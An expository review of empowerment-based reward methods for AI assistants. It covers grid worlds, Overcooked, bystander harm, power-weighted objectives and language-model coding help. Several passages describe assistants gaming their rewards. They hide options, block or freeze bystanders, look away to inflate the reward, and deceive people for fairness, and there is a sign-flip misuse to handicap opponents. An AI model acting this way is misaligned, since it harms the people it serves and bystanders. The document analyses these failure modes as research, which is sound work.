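In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) wanted a helper that doesn't need to know its partner's goal, because people's goals can be hard to express and even contradictory. They reward the helper for giving the partner more choice, which they measure in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of different states the partner could be in after a fixed number of steps. Entropic choice is the uncertainty about that later state, given how the partner tends to behave. Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the partner's next action, so measuring it doesn't require predicting the environment.

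Suppose the partner is at a crossroads and takes the north road 70% of the time and each of the other three roads 10% of the time. One step ahead, its discrete choice is four states. Its entropic choice and immediate choice are both 1.36 bits, less than the maximum of 2 bits, because it usually goes north.

Immediate choice takes the least computation, but it falls when the partner decides what to do. A partner that has seen an apple heads straight for it, so a helper rewarded for immediate choice could get more reward by keeping the apple out of sight.

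Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in grid worlds, a foraging game and a game of tag. In one grid the helper could open a door for its partner. In another, the helper sometimes blocked a dead-end corridor. A partner in a corridor can reach fewer squares than one in the open, so a helper that looks only a few steps ahead may earn more reward by keeping its partner out, even if the partner's goal is at the far end.

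In the game of tag, the helper protected its partner from opponents trying to catch it. A partner with a pursuer close behind has little immediate choice, since there may be only one sensible way to run. When the helper holds off the pursuer, the partner can do other things. The helper's reward doesn't include the pursuers' options, so the helper isn't penalized for restricting them.

Overall, the helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. This is a demanding comparison because the cooperative agents were trained for the task itself.

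### Measuring what the partner's action changes

Myers and colleagues reward an assistant for the person's effective empowerment. Their method learns to predict later states from recorded behaviour:

1. Record the current state, both agents' actions, and a state some random number of steps later.
2. Train one network to summarize the current state and both actions, and another to summarize the later state. Multiplying the two summaries together gives a score. Training raises the score for pairs that really occurred together and lowers it for mismatched pairs.
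3. Train a third network in the same way as the first, but without the person's action.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. Apart from a constant, the difference is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state became once the person's action was known.
5. Use this difference as the assistant's reward, and keep updating the networks as the assistant learns.

For example, suppose soup has a 30% chance of being ready later on average, but a 60% chance if the person has just picked up an onion. If the person picks up an onion and the soup is later ready, the assistant earns log₂(0.6/0.3) = 1 bit. The assistant earns a negative reward if the person's action made the later state less likely. The average reward over many cases is the mutual information.

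Both scores take the assistant's current action into account, so the assistant gets no direct credit for what that action does by itself. Leaving the action out of the scores made learning noticeably worse on crowded grids. Myers and colleagues suspect that including it removes uncertainty from the predictions.

### Blocks and soup

On the easiest block-moving grid, which had two blocks, the new assistant did about as well as the earlier variance method but learned more slowly. On more crowded grids, it did much better than the variance method. A version that considered only the immediate reward, without planning ahead, did far worse.

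The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare food in a shared kitchen. The "person" was a program trained to imitate human play. These are the average scores with each assistant:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
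| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method scored 21% to 40% higher than an assistant that acted at random. The two older approaches mostly did worse than random, so beating them is weak evidence for the new method. The comparison also didn't include an assistant trained directly on the kitchen's score, which would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. An assistant trained on the score might have finished the fuller pot first, but this assistant's reward favoured making the person's own action have an effect.

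### Reachable by whom?

If the crossroads is so icy that the partner slides down a random road whatever it does, its discrete choice is still four and its entropic choice rises to 2 bits. Its immediate choice stays at 1.36 bits because it still tries to go north, but its empowerment is 0. The method of Myers and colleagues would also give 0, because knowing the partner's action wouldn't help predict where it ends up.

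Entropic choice also counts many states as reachable when a helper carries its partner to random places, even though the partner can't choose among them. Measuring the effect of the partner's action avoids this mistake.

However, effective empowerment depends on people's habits, so an assistant rewarded only for it could block a fire exit that nobody has ever opened with boxes and lose no reward, at least until a fire broke out.

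Ignoring unused options can also be an advantage. In the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues with seven irrelevant switches, ordinary empowerment is higher with the switches. But a person pursuing one of the four goals never touches the switches, so their actual behaviour generates 0 bits of influence through them and 2 bits when the goals are reachable. A measure based on actual behaviour would therefore rank the useful interface higher, provided the person doesn't flip the switches anyway.

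### When more influence means more reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals. As far as they know, it was the first formal link of this kind. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where *J* is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the goals they might have. The number β measures how strongly the person favours better actions, and *e* is about 2.72. If the effective empowerment is 0.25 and β equals *e*, the average reward must be at least 0.5. If β is 10, the guarantee falls to about 0.14, so it is weaker for people who choose more reliably.

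The theorem assumes that the person's rewards are spread evenly over all states, with no state more likely to matter than another. It also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. In the proof, the person's state in the distant future doesn't depend on their current state, so the result doesn't cover irrevocable decisions.

The proof also shows that the measure can register influence where there is none. Over a very long horizon, the person's current action has no lasting effect, but it still predicts where they will be, because both depend on their goal. If someone always whistles before going to the kitchen, the whistling raises the measure even though it doesn't get them there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person follows a fixed plan for each goal, all the information that passes from their actions to the outcome is information about which goal they have.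 A method designed to avoid inferring goals can therefore reward situations in which the goal is easy to infer.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer account of when the link between empowerment and reward holds. In its setting, an agent learns a set of skills, is then told what earns a reward, and picks the best skill. If there are finitely many states and the rewards are random and favour no state, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed fraction of its empowerment.

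Even with this guarantee, a state with less empowerment can be the better one. Suppose one door lets you choose reliably between two rooms, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. Another lets you choose among three rooms but takes you to a wrong one 20% of the time, which gives 0.66 bits. If the rooms' values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best choice is worth 0.56 on average behind the first door and 0.59 behind the second.

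The guarantee fails entirely if some states matter much more than others, or if states vary continuously. A robot that can put a cup down at any of a million distinguishable points within one millimetre has about 20 bits of control, but nobody cares which point it picks. Most physical tasks involve states that vary continuously and differ greatly in importance, so neither theorem gives much assurance about an assistant in a real home.

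### Keeping options open and giving them up

Ji and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of empowerment with a hiker. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment takes one of the trails down. An assistant that maximizes its partner's potential empowerment will get in the way when the partner wants to leave the peak.

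Suppose a person is choosing between two courses, and enrolling in one permanently rules out the other. A helper rewarded each day with the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach earns 1 bit a day while the person is undecided and nothing after they enrol. It would therefore earn the most by keeping the person from enrolling in either course.

Effective empowerment rewards making a decision. If people choose each of two courses half the time, enrolling is worth 1 bit, because that action determines which course they will be taking at any later date. Delaying the decision changes the reward only by discounting it.

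In this example, effective empowerment would be much lower if the person could switch courses every morning than if they made a lasting commitment. If they tossed a coin each day, today's choice would reveal almost nothing about a later date. With later rewards discounted by 10% a day, all those mornings together would be worth about 0.07 bits.

This doesn't resolve the conflict that Myers and colleagues describe, in which pursuing one goal limits a person's ability to pursue others. The reward doesn't account for how much the person wants to be a nurse. Enrolling earns 1 bit only once. If it also rules out three later decisions worth 1 bit each, the assistant gains by preventing enrollment, unless those decisions are so distant that discounting makes them negligible. If the person was always going to choose nursing, enrolling earns nothing, so even one later choice outweighs it.

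A designer could have the assistant stop protecting a person's options once the person has clearly decided. But the assistant would then have to recognize when that has happened, which requires some of the goal inference that these methods were meant to avoid.

### Looking away and reversing the sign

Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might earn reward without helping. For example, suppose an exit is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the person always walks toward it. If the assistant can see the exit, it learns nothing new from the person's action, so the reward is 0. If the assistant looks away from the exit, it learns from the person's first step which side they will end up on, and the reward rises to 1 bit even though the person has gained no control.

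A system that plans with a model of the world could make a similar mistake without moving a camera. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes how training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and hence "wishful thinking" about people. The model might show people having power they don't have.

Even so, designers sometimes need to leave things out deliberately. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, but counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had also counted health, an agent could have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health. An assistant that counted a person's control over their health would have the same problem, because being able to make yourself ill is also a form of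 control.

Putting a minus sign in front of the reward trains an assistant to reduce a person's influence, as the dungeon enemy did to the player. Myers and colleagues point out how easy this change is and imagine someone using it to handicap political opponents. Their method needs only a record of what the person does and what happens afterwards, not a hand-written model of the person. This makes it easier both to apply to new tasks and to misuse.

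### What has changed since 2024

*Scaling Empowered Agents* gives a way to estimate potential empowerment, which removes one practical reason for settling for effective empowerment. The method learns many skills from each state, then trains a second policy to reach states where those skills have distinguishable results. Agents in Crafter learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. But they were increasing their own empowerment, and nobody has yet shown that the same method makes a good assistant. Ellis and colleagues instead applied effective empowerment to language-model assistants.

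The 2024 method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. Newer Overcooked studies do include human players, but they aim to raise the team's score. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent trains with partners of different styles and skill levels before playing with people. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the agent predicts its partner's behaviour before choosing an action. If it expects the person to deliver a finished soup, it starts on onions for the next one. With human partners, the full agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of two versions with parts of the prediction method removed. The main advantage of an empowerment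 reward is that the assistant doesn't have to assume what the person's goal is. Overcooked can't show this advantage because every player wants to make soup.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of power removes the incentive to provide useless switches. Their 2026 paper is theoretical, however, and leaves large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper. The 2025 paper on maximizing long-term human power lists strategic manipulation of people's beliefs among the measure's possible effects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a system with this kind of objective can also game the choice of which goals to count.

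## Helping one person at a bystander's expense

The assistants in the last two sections each had one person to help, but homes and hospitals have more people in them. A robot that fetches things for a nurse also moves among patients and visitors. They are bystanders, people who share the environment but aren't being assisted. Bystanders' experience can determine whether anyone keeps using the robot. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their caregiver's life a lot easier.

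A reward for one partner's empowerment doesn't count bystanders' empowerment, as in the flock where 99 agents served one leader. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how this omission affects a bystander when an assistant helps another person, called the user. A later version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, also covers goal inference.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

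Yang and colleagues define the loss by comparing a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

*J*_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the reference assistant's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D*_B is above zero.

They then prove a theorem about trade-off actions. Compared with some other available action, a trade-off action raises the user's future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be the least by which the trained assistant's use of such actions exceeds the reference assistant's, added up over time. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Then

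$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \varepsilon,$$

so the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ_B is greater than ε. For example, suppose each closing of a corridor costs the bystander 0.5 bits, and the trained assistant closes it four more times than the reference assistant would. The bystander loses at least 2 bits this way. If the assistant's other behaviour gives back at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5.

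The theorem does little more than add up losses and subtract the largest possible gains. It doesn't show that an assistant will often take trade-off actions. The user's gain, δ_U, is the assistant's motive for taking them, but it doesn't appear in the final inequality.

If the assistant closes a bottleneck by blocking a passage, the bystander can reach only some of the squares it could have reached otherwise. This is a trade-off action if it also increases the user's empowerment. That can happen because the assistant frees the user by moving a block into the passage, or because a bystander on the far side can no longer get in the user's way.

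### The test on small grids

Each grid is five squares by five and contains walls and movable blocks. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and each gets a reward that doesn't depend on the other's. They can stand on the same goal square at once, so the task doesn't make them compete. Both follow the shortest path, and they can't move blocks or walk through each other.

The layout generator starts the user in a square with few free neighbours and puts blocks next to it. It places the remaining blocks away from the bystander's shortest path and rejects the layout if the bystander can't reach its goal. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain, while the bystander has a lot to lose.

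Yang and colleagues tested four levels of assistant ability on 100 layouts each. At two levels, the assistant has a body and can move only the blocks next to it. It can only push them at one of these levels, and can both push and pull them at the other. At the third level, it has no body and can move any block on the grid. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps. The baseline assistant acts at random.

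To estimate three-step empowerment, the program simulates many short walks for each possible first move, with every later move and everyone else's moves chosen at random. It measures how much information the first move gives about where the walker ends up. This produces much smaller numbers than the full definition, which lets an agent plan all three moves. On open ground, an agent that can step in four directions has 4 bits of three-step empowerment by the full definition but only about 0.62 bits by this estimate. The estimate can still rank positions usefully, but it gives little weight to a route that takes several deliberate steps to use.

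For comparison, the researchers trained a goal-inference assistant to maximize the user's chance of reaching the goal. This assistant can see the user's goal, unlike the assistants that had to guess which square someone wanted, so any harm it does to the bystander can't come from a wrong guess.

The assistants disempowered the bystander in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
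|---|---|---|
| Move adjacent blocks (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any block | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference had the higher rate at every level. With 100 layouts each, the first two gaps, of six and five percentage points, could be due to chance, but the 27-point gap for the assistant that can move any block is much harder to explain that way. So the problem isn't specific to empowerment, and knowing exactly what the user wants doesn't solve it.

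The 96% rate is for goal inference when the assistant can freeze the bystander. A moving bystander might block the user's path, and freezing it removes that risk. The assistant's reward doesn't account for the bystander, so there is no penalty for freezing it. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment has less reason to freeze a distant bystander, because over three mostly random steps that bystander hardly affects where the user can go.

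### Four ways to get in the way

An assistant with a body can disempower the bystander just by standing on the bystander's goal, because the bystander can't enter an occupied square. The assistant has no reason to move unless it is also blocking the user.

The assistant can also create a bottleneck. In one grid from the first version of the paper, a block shuts the user into a corner beside a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes the block, which frees the user but closes the hallway to the bystander. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead. The assistant could also pull blocks in that grid, so it could have reopened the hallway, but it never did.

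In other cases the bystander ends up shut in, and the assistant leaves it there because letting it out wouldn't increase the reward. The fourth way is to freeze the bystander. In a hand-designed grid, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment also learned to do this. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose while the bystander's fell.

The first version of the paper tested four such grids with four rewards: estimated empowerment, the variance substitute from Du and colleagues, and the discrete and entropic choice measures from Franzmeyer and colleagues. The bystander lost significantly in every combination. When the assistant could push blocks but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much, so weakening an assistant isn't a reliable way to protect bystanders.

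The researchers also tried 110 combinations of positions in the hallway grid for the goal and for a key that each person had to touch first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the block there. The conflict persisted when the two people had different goals, which suggests that the floor plan caused it rather than their goals. The hallway was a rivalrous option only because the assistant could free the user by pushing the block into it.

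### Adding the bystander to the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues call this sum joint empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues used the same name for how much a group of agents could affect the world together. The group's empowerment can be less than the sum of its members' separate empowerments, as it was for the two agents whose switches together chose a room.

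The remedy helped the bystander more than the researchers had expected. In the 106 layouts where the original reward had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward fell significantly compared with when the assistant served the user alone.

A 2025 conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, described such extensions as letting an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results support this for the bystander, but the extensions leave the user worse off, though the user may still be better off than with no useful help. In the one layout the paper shows in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the joint objective than with a random assistant.

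Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. Someone who buys a wheelchair robot may accept a short delay so that the robot doesn't block a neighbour's door, but may stop using it if it tries to help every passer-by as much as its owner. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lower reward for the user may reflect broader social values, but leave the question open. A designer could give the user's empowerment more weight than the bystander's, but would then have to decide how much control a bystander may lose for the user's convenience.

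Adding the two numbers also doesn't stop the assistant from reducing the bystander's control to increase the user's. If closing a corridor gives the user 3 bits and takes 2 from the bystander, the sum goes up by 1 and the assistant closes it. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people come and go.

### How far the grid results carry

The choice of reference assistant affects what counts as harm. Suppose a bystander would have 2 bits of empowerment with no assistant. A random assistant that keeps getting in the way reduces this to 1 bit, and the trained assistant reduces it to 1.5. Under the definition, the trained assistant hasn't disempowered the bystander, even though the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

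The opposite can happen to a bystander who is shut in. A random assistant sometimes moves the right block by luck and lets the bystander out. A trained assistant that never touches that block therefore counts as disempowering, even if it did nothing to trap the bystander. Comparing each trained assistant with both a random assistant and one that stays still would help distinguish harming the bystander from failing to help.

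The simulated people also behave too simply. They keep following the shortest path and don't change how they act toward the assistant. A real bystander might ask the robot to move the block or might switch the robot off, and a considerate user might give way. Real people can also make things worse, for example by learning to avoid a corridor where a robot often stands.

Finally, a grid with 25 squares, some of them filled with walls and blocks, leaves little room to go around an obstacle. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout. The percentages therefore show that bystander harm is common where space is tight and the user starts out nearly trapped, but not how often it would happen in a house or a hospital ward.

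There is little evidence from real use either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants can disempower people, but it studies effects on individual users. It leaves to future work how one user might disempower another through an assistant.

### Weighing power across many people

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, from 2025, Heitzig and Potham propose a reward that includes everyone from the start. They start from each person's power *W*, a goal-based measure like the one applied earlier to the eight rooms, and combine these values as

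$$U=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta},$$

where the sum is over all the people *h* whom the robot takes into account. The robot tries to keep *U* high over a long period, with later values counting for less. A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Setting η above 1 discourages the robot from making everyone powerful at one time and powerless at another.

With ξ set to 1, the value they choose, each person who can reliably attain *k* different goals adds 1/*k* to the sum in the brackets. The robot's reward is higher when this sum is smaller. Someone with a single attainable goal adds 1, someone with two adds 1/2 and someone with eight adds 1/8. Giving more power to someone who already has a lot therefore reduces the sum only slightly.

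An invented choice shows how this differs from adding up bits. The assistant can close a corridor, which helps the user more, or leave it open:

| | User | Bystander | Total bits | Sum in the brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor closed | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | 1.06 |
| Corridor open | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 | 0.75 |

A reward for the user's power alone and a reward for total power both favour closing the corridor. The weighted reward favours leaving it open because it gives more weight to the bystander's last bit than to the user's two extra bits.

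Small losses can still be worth imposing. When people have many options, taking one from a person with *k* options is justified if it gives at least two to someone else with *k* options, or at least five to someone with 2*k*.

Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last choice between two things. With ξ at 1, if two people have 1 bit each, the robot will never prefer to take one person's bit, however much the other gains. But this is guaranteed only when just one other person gains. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes one person's bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, and the robot prefers the new arrangement.

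In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit, as long as *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against 1,000 others would require a ξ of about 10. But at that value, one person with 1 bit adds as much to the sum as 1,024 people with 2 bits each, so the robot might devote most of its effort to one person who is very hard to help. When choosing ξ, a designer therefore has to balance protecting one person against large groups with giving weight to gains for everyone else.

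### What the weighting does in small examples

In their analyses of small invented situations, the weighting doesn't always produce equality. If a robot divides a resource between two people and each person's power grows in proportion to their share, the robot splits it evenly. But if each person's power in bits is the square of their share, the robot gives a whole unit to one person. An even split would give each person 0.25 bits, for a sum of 1.68. Giving everything to one person gives them 1 bit and the other none, for a sum of 1.5, and the robot prefers the lower sum. This could matter for resources that are useless in small amounts, such as a wheelchair divided between two people.

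The robot can also have reason to deceive people for the sake of fairness. In another example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal three-quarters of the time. If neither does, each succeeds a sixth of the time. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds.

Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other will refuse. With an exponent of 2 in the power measure, the sum in the brackets is then 3.6, compared with 10 if one person cooperates and the other, correctly expecting this, refuses. The robot favors this outcome partly because it is more equal. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what they do.

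The 2025 paper also includes a learning experiment, but with only one robot and one person. A locked door separates the person from a goal square that the robot doesn't know about. The robot's reward counts every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way.

This shows that the reward can produce a useful sequence of actions without goal inference. It doesn't test the weighting between people, because it involves only one person. The proofs by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues about goal-based power also assume a single person. Nobody appears to have run the weighted reward on the layouts where Yang and colleagues found bystander disempowerment, which would test whether the reward prevents it as intended.

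Heitzig and Potham also suggest a way to keep the user first. The robot would infer one person's goals and assist with them as usual, but could take only actions that aren't expected to reduce the group's long-term power. In the hallway grid, it could still free the user by stepping aside, and the rule might stop it from filling the hallway. However, a bystander could still lose power if enough other people gained it, because the rule protects the group's power rather than each member's. The rule also protects only the people the robot includes in the group, so a visitor missing from its model would be no better protected than the bystander was under the original reward.

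## Language-model assistants: room for the user's choices, and reliance on the assistant

Coding assistants suggest text while a programmer types. A long suggestion can include choices the programmer hasn't made yet, and someone who accepts it then has to find and fix the part that was wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and then stops. Their method, Empower, applies effective empowerment, previously used in block grids and Overcooked, to language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text.

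### Where the suggestion ends

Empower needs only a collection of finished programs. It uses each one as follows:

1. Cut the program at a random point.
2. Have a language model compute how likely the text after the cut was, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Multiply these probabilities together as the text goes on.
3. Find the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
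4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and stop.

The designer sets the threshold, 2^−η, by choosing η. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the next pieces are "range(" with probability 0.95, "n" with 0.92 and "):" with 0.98, for a combined probability of 0.86. The loop's first instruction has a probability of only 0.4, so including it would lower the combined probability to 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the suggestion ends at the colon, and the programmer decides what the loop does.

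Effective empowerment, the information that the programmer's next token gives about the later text, can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. Writing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little control by leaving it to the assistant.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that unpredictable text matters. If a programmer might give a variable any of eight equally likely names, the choice carries 3 bits, and the name then recurs throughout the later text. But the program does the same thing whichever name the programmer picks, which is the same problem as with the ten lamps and two doors.

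Empower selects training examples using a rough upper bound on how much writing them would empower a person. It doesn't reward the assistant for any measured increase in a person's empowerment. This method needs few resources, but the people it is meant to empower play no part in the training.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

A language model wrote the programs used for training while attempting 4,138 contest problems. Ellis and colleagues also used language models as simulated programmers in the main test. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. They compared Empower with untrained assistants, with or without a length limit, and with assistants trained to continue for a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of 554 problems solved.

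| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, though the two-point lead in the fifth could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192%, is relative to a trained baseline that often did worse than an untrained assistant. The paper also gives no result for a simulated programmer working alone, so the test compares kinds of help but doesn't show that help was better than none.

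Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Each person worked on one problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model, untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (one-sided *p* = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long.

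This is good evidence that people liked the assistant, but weaker evidence that it stopped in the right places. The simulations used η = 0.32, a threshold of 80%. The human study used η = 4, a threshold of about 6%, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. At that threshold, a suggestion can continue past several real choices, and in the example above it would continue into the body of the loop. People may have just liked shorter and rarer suggestions, which a baseline with suggestions of the same length would have tested. The study doesn't report whether people got further with either assistant, and nobody worked alone again afterwards.

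### The agent's own empowerment as a measure of ability

Song and colleagues also estimate effective empowerment for language models, but they measure the agent's own empowerment, with no user in the formula. They propose this measure for comparing agents' abilities without writing a goal and a scoring rule for every task.

In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut an agent's empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four areas. The fourth, shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could already navigate well and the hard part was reasoning about prices. When all four areas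 were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

The failures resemble the useless switches in earlier examples. On the simulated Reddit site, one model left for the real Reddit in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment but didn't complete the task. In a test of customer service for a shop, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the weakest models had the highest empowerment. They made up many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. For an airline, empowerment and reward ranked three models in the same order, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

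The measure did detect when an agent gained access. In one test, the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage an online shop. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't. The measure could help someone monitor an agent for unexpected gains in control.

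The score would be a poor reward for an assistant because it leaves out the user. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeker.

### Measuring with the assistant and without it

Even measuring the user's own empowerment can be misleading, because the assistant is part of the environment in which empowerment is measured. Suppose a person can write eight kinds of program alone and sixteen with an assistant. After six months of using the assistant, they can write thirty-two kinds with its help but only four alone. A second person, who started with the same ability and practised without an assistant, can now write sixteen kinds alone.

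| | With the assistant | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| After six months with the assistant | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| After six months of practice without it | not measured | 4 bits |

An assistant rewarded for the person's empowerment, measured while it is helping, gains 1 bit of reward. The person's empowerment without the assistant falls by 1 bit, leaving it 2 bits lower than if they had practiced.

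The gap between the two columns measures dependence. It grows from 1 bit to 3, and by the end the person needs the assistant for 28 of the 32 kinds of program. But the gap can widen without anyone losing a skill, if the assistant improves and the person stays the same. Detecting a lost skill requires testing people alone before and after they use the assistant, and detecting missed learning requires a comparison group that never had it.

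A designer could include the unaided figure in the reward with a weight of *q*, and give the assisted figure a weight of 1 − *q*. In this example, the person's decline would then change the reward by 1 − 2*q* bits, which is an increase unless *q* is at least one half. Training the assistant as if it might be unavailable one day in ten would set *q* to only 0.1, which is not enough, just as a small risk of the driver's failure didn't make walking better than the sixteen-room cart.

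The unaided figure is also harder to obtain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of people using AI at work provide much more information about how people use existing abilities than about how they form new ones. A company could record increases in the first column of the table for years without having any data for the second.

Empower tests whether a language model can predict the text, but not whether the user could have written it. When the assistant completes a standard loop, an expert loses nothing, but a beginner may miss practice they need to learn to write loops themselves.

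### Practice with help, then an exam without it

Nobody appears to have measured people's unaided empowerment in bits before and after they used an assistant. Researchers have instead measured test scores, which show whether people can reach a set goal, not how many goals they could reach. The assistants in these studies were also trained without an empowerment reward, so the results can show that people become dependent on assistants trained for other objectives, but not whether an empowerment reward would increase or reduce that dependence.

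*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest classroom experiment. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. After a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades.

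The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Some had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same language model, GPT-4, with extra instructions. These included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives results equivalent to these average scores:

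| | Practice | Exam alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the students without AI. Anyone who had only the practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base helped. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left scores on the exam, which students took without the tutor, almost unchanged.

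Wrong answers from GPT Base don't explain the harm well. It was right only 51% of the time, and its logical errors lowered practice scores, but students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it tended to make such errors. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly missed out on working through the problems. But the two tutors differed in whether they gave hints and in whether they had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

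The students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise. Asking users whether an assistant has made them more capable is therefore a poor substitute for testing them without it.

### Newer experiments on skill and persistence

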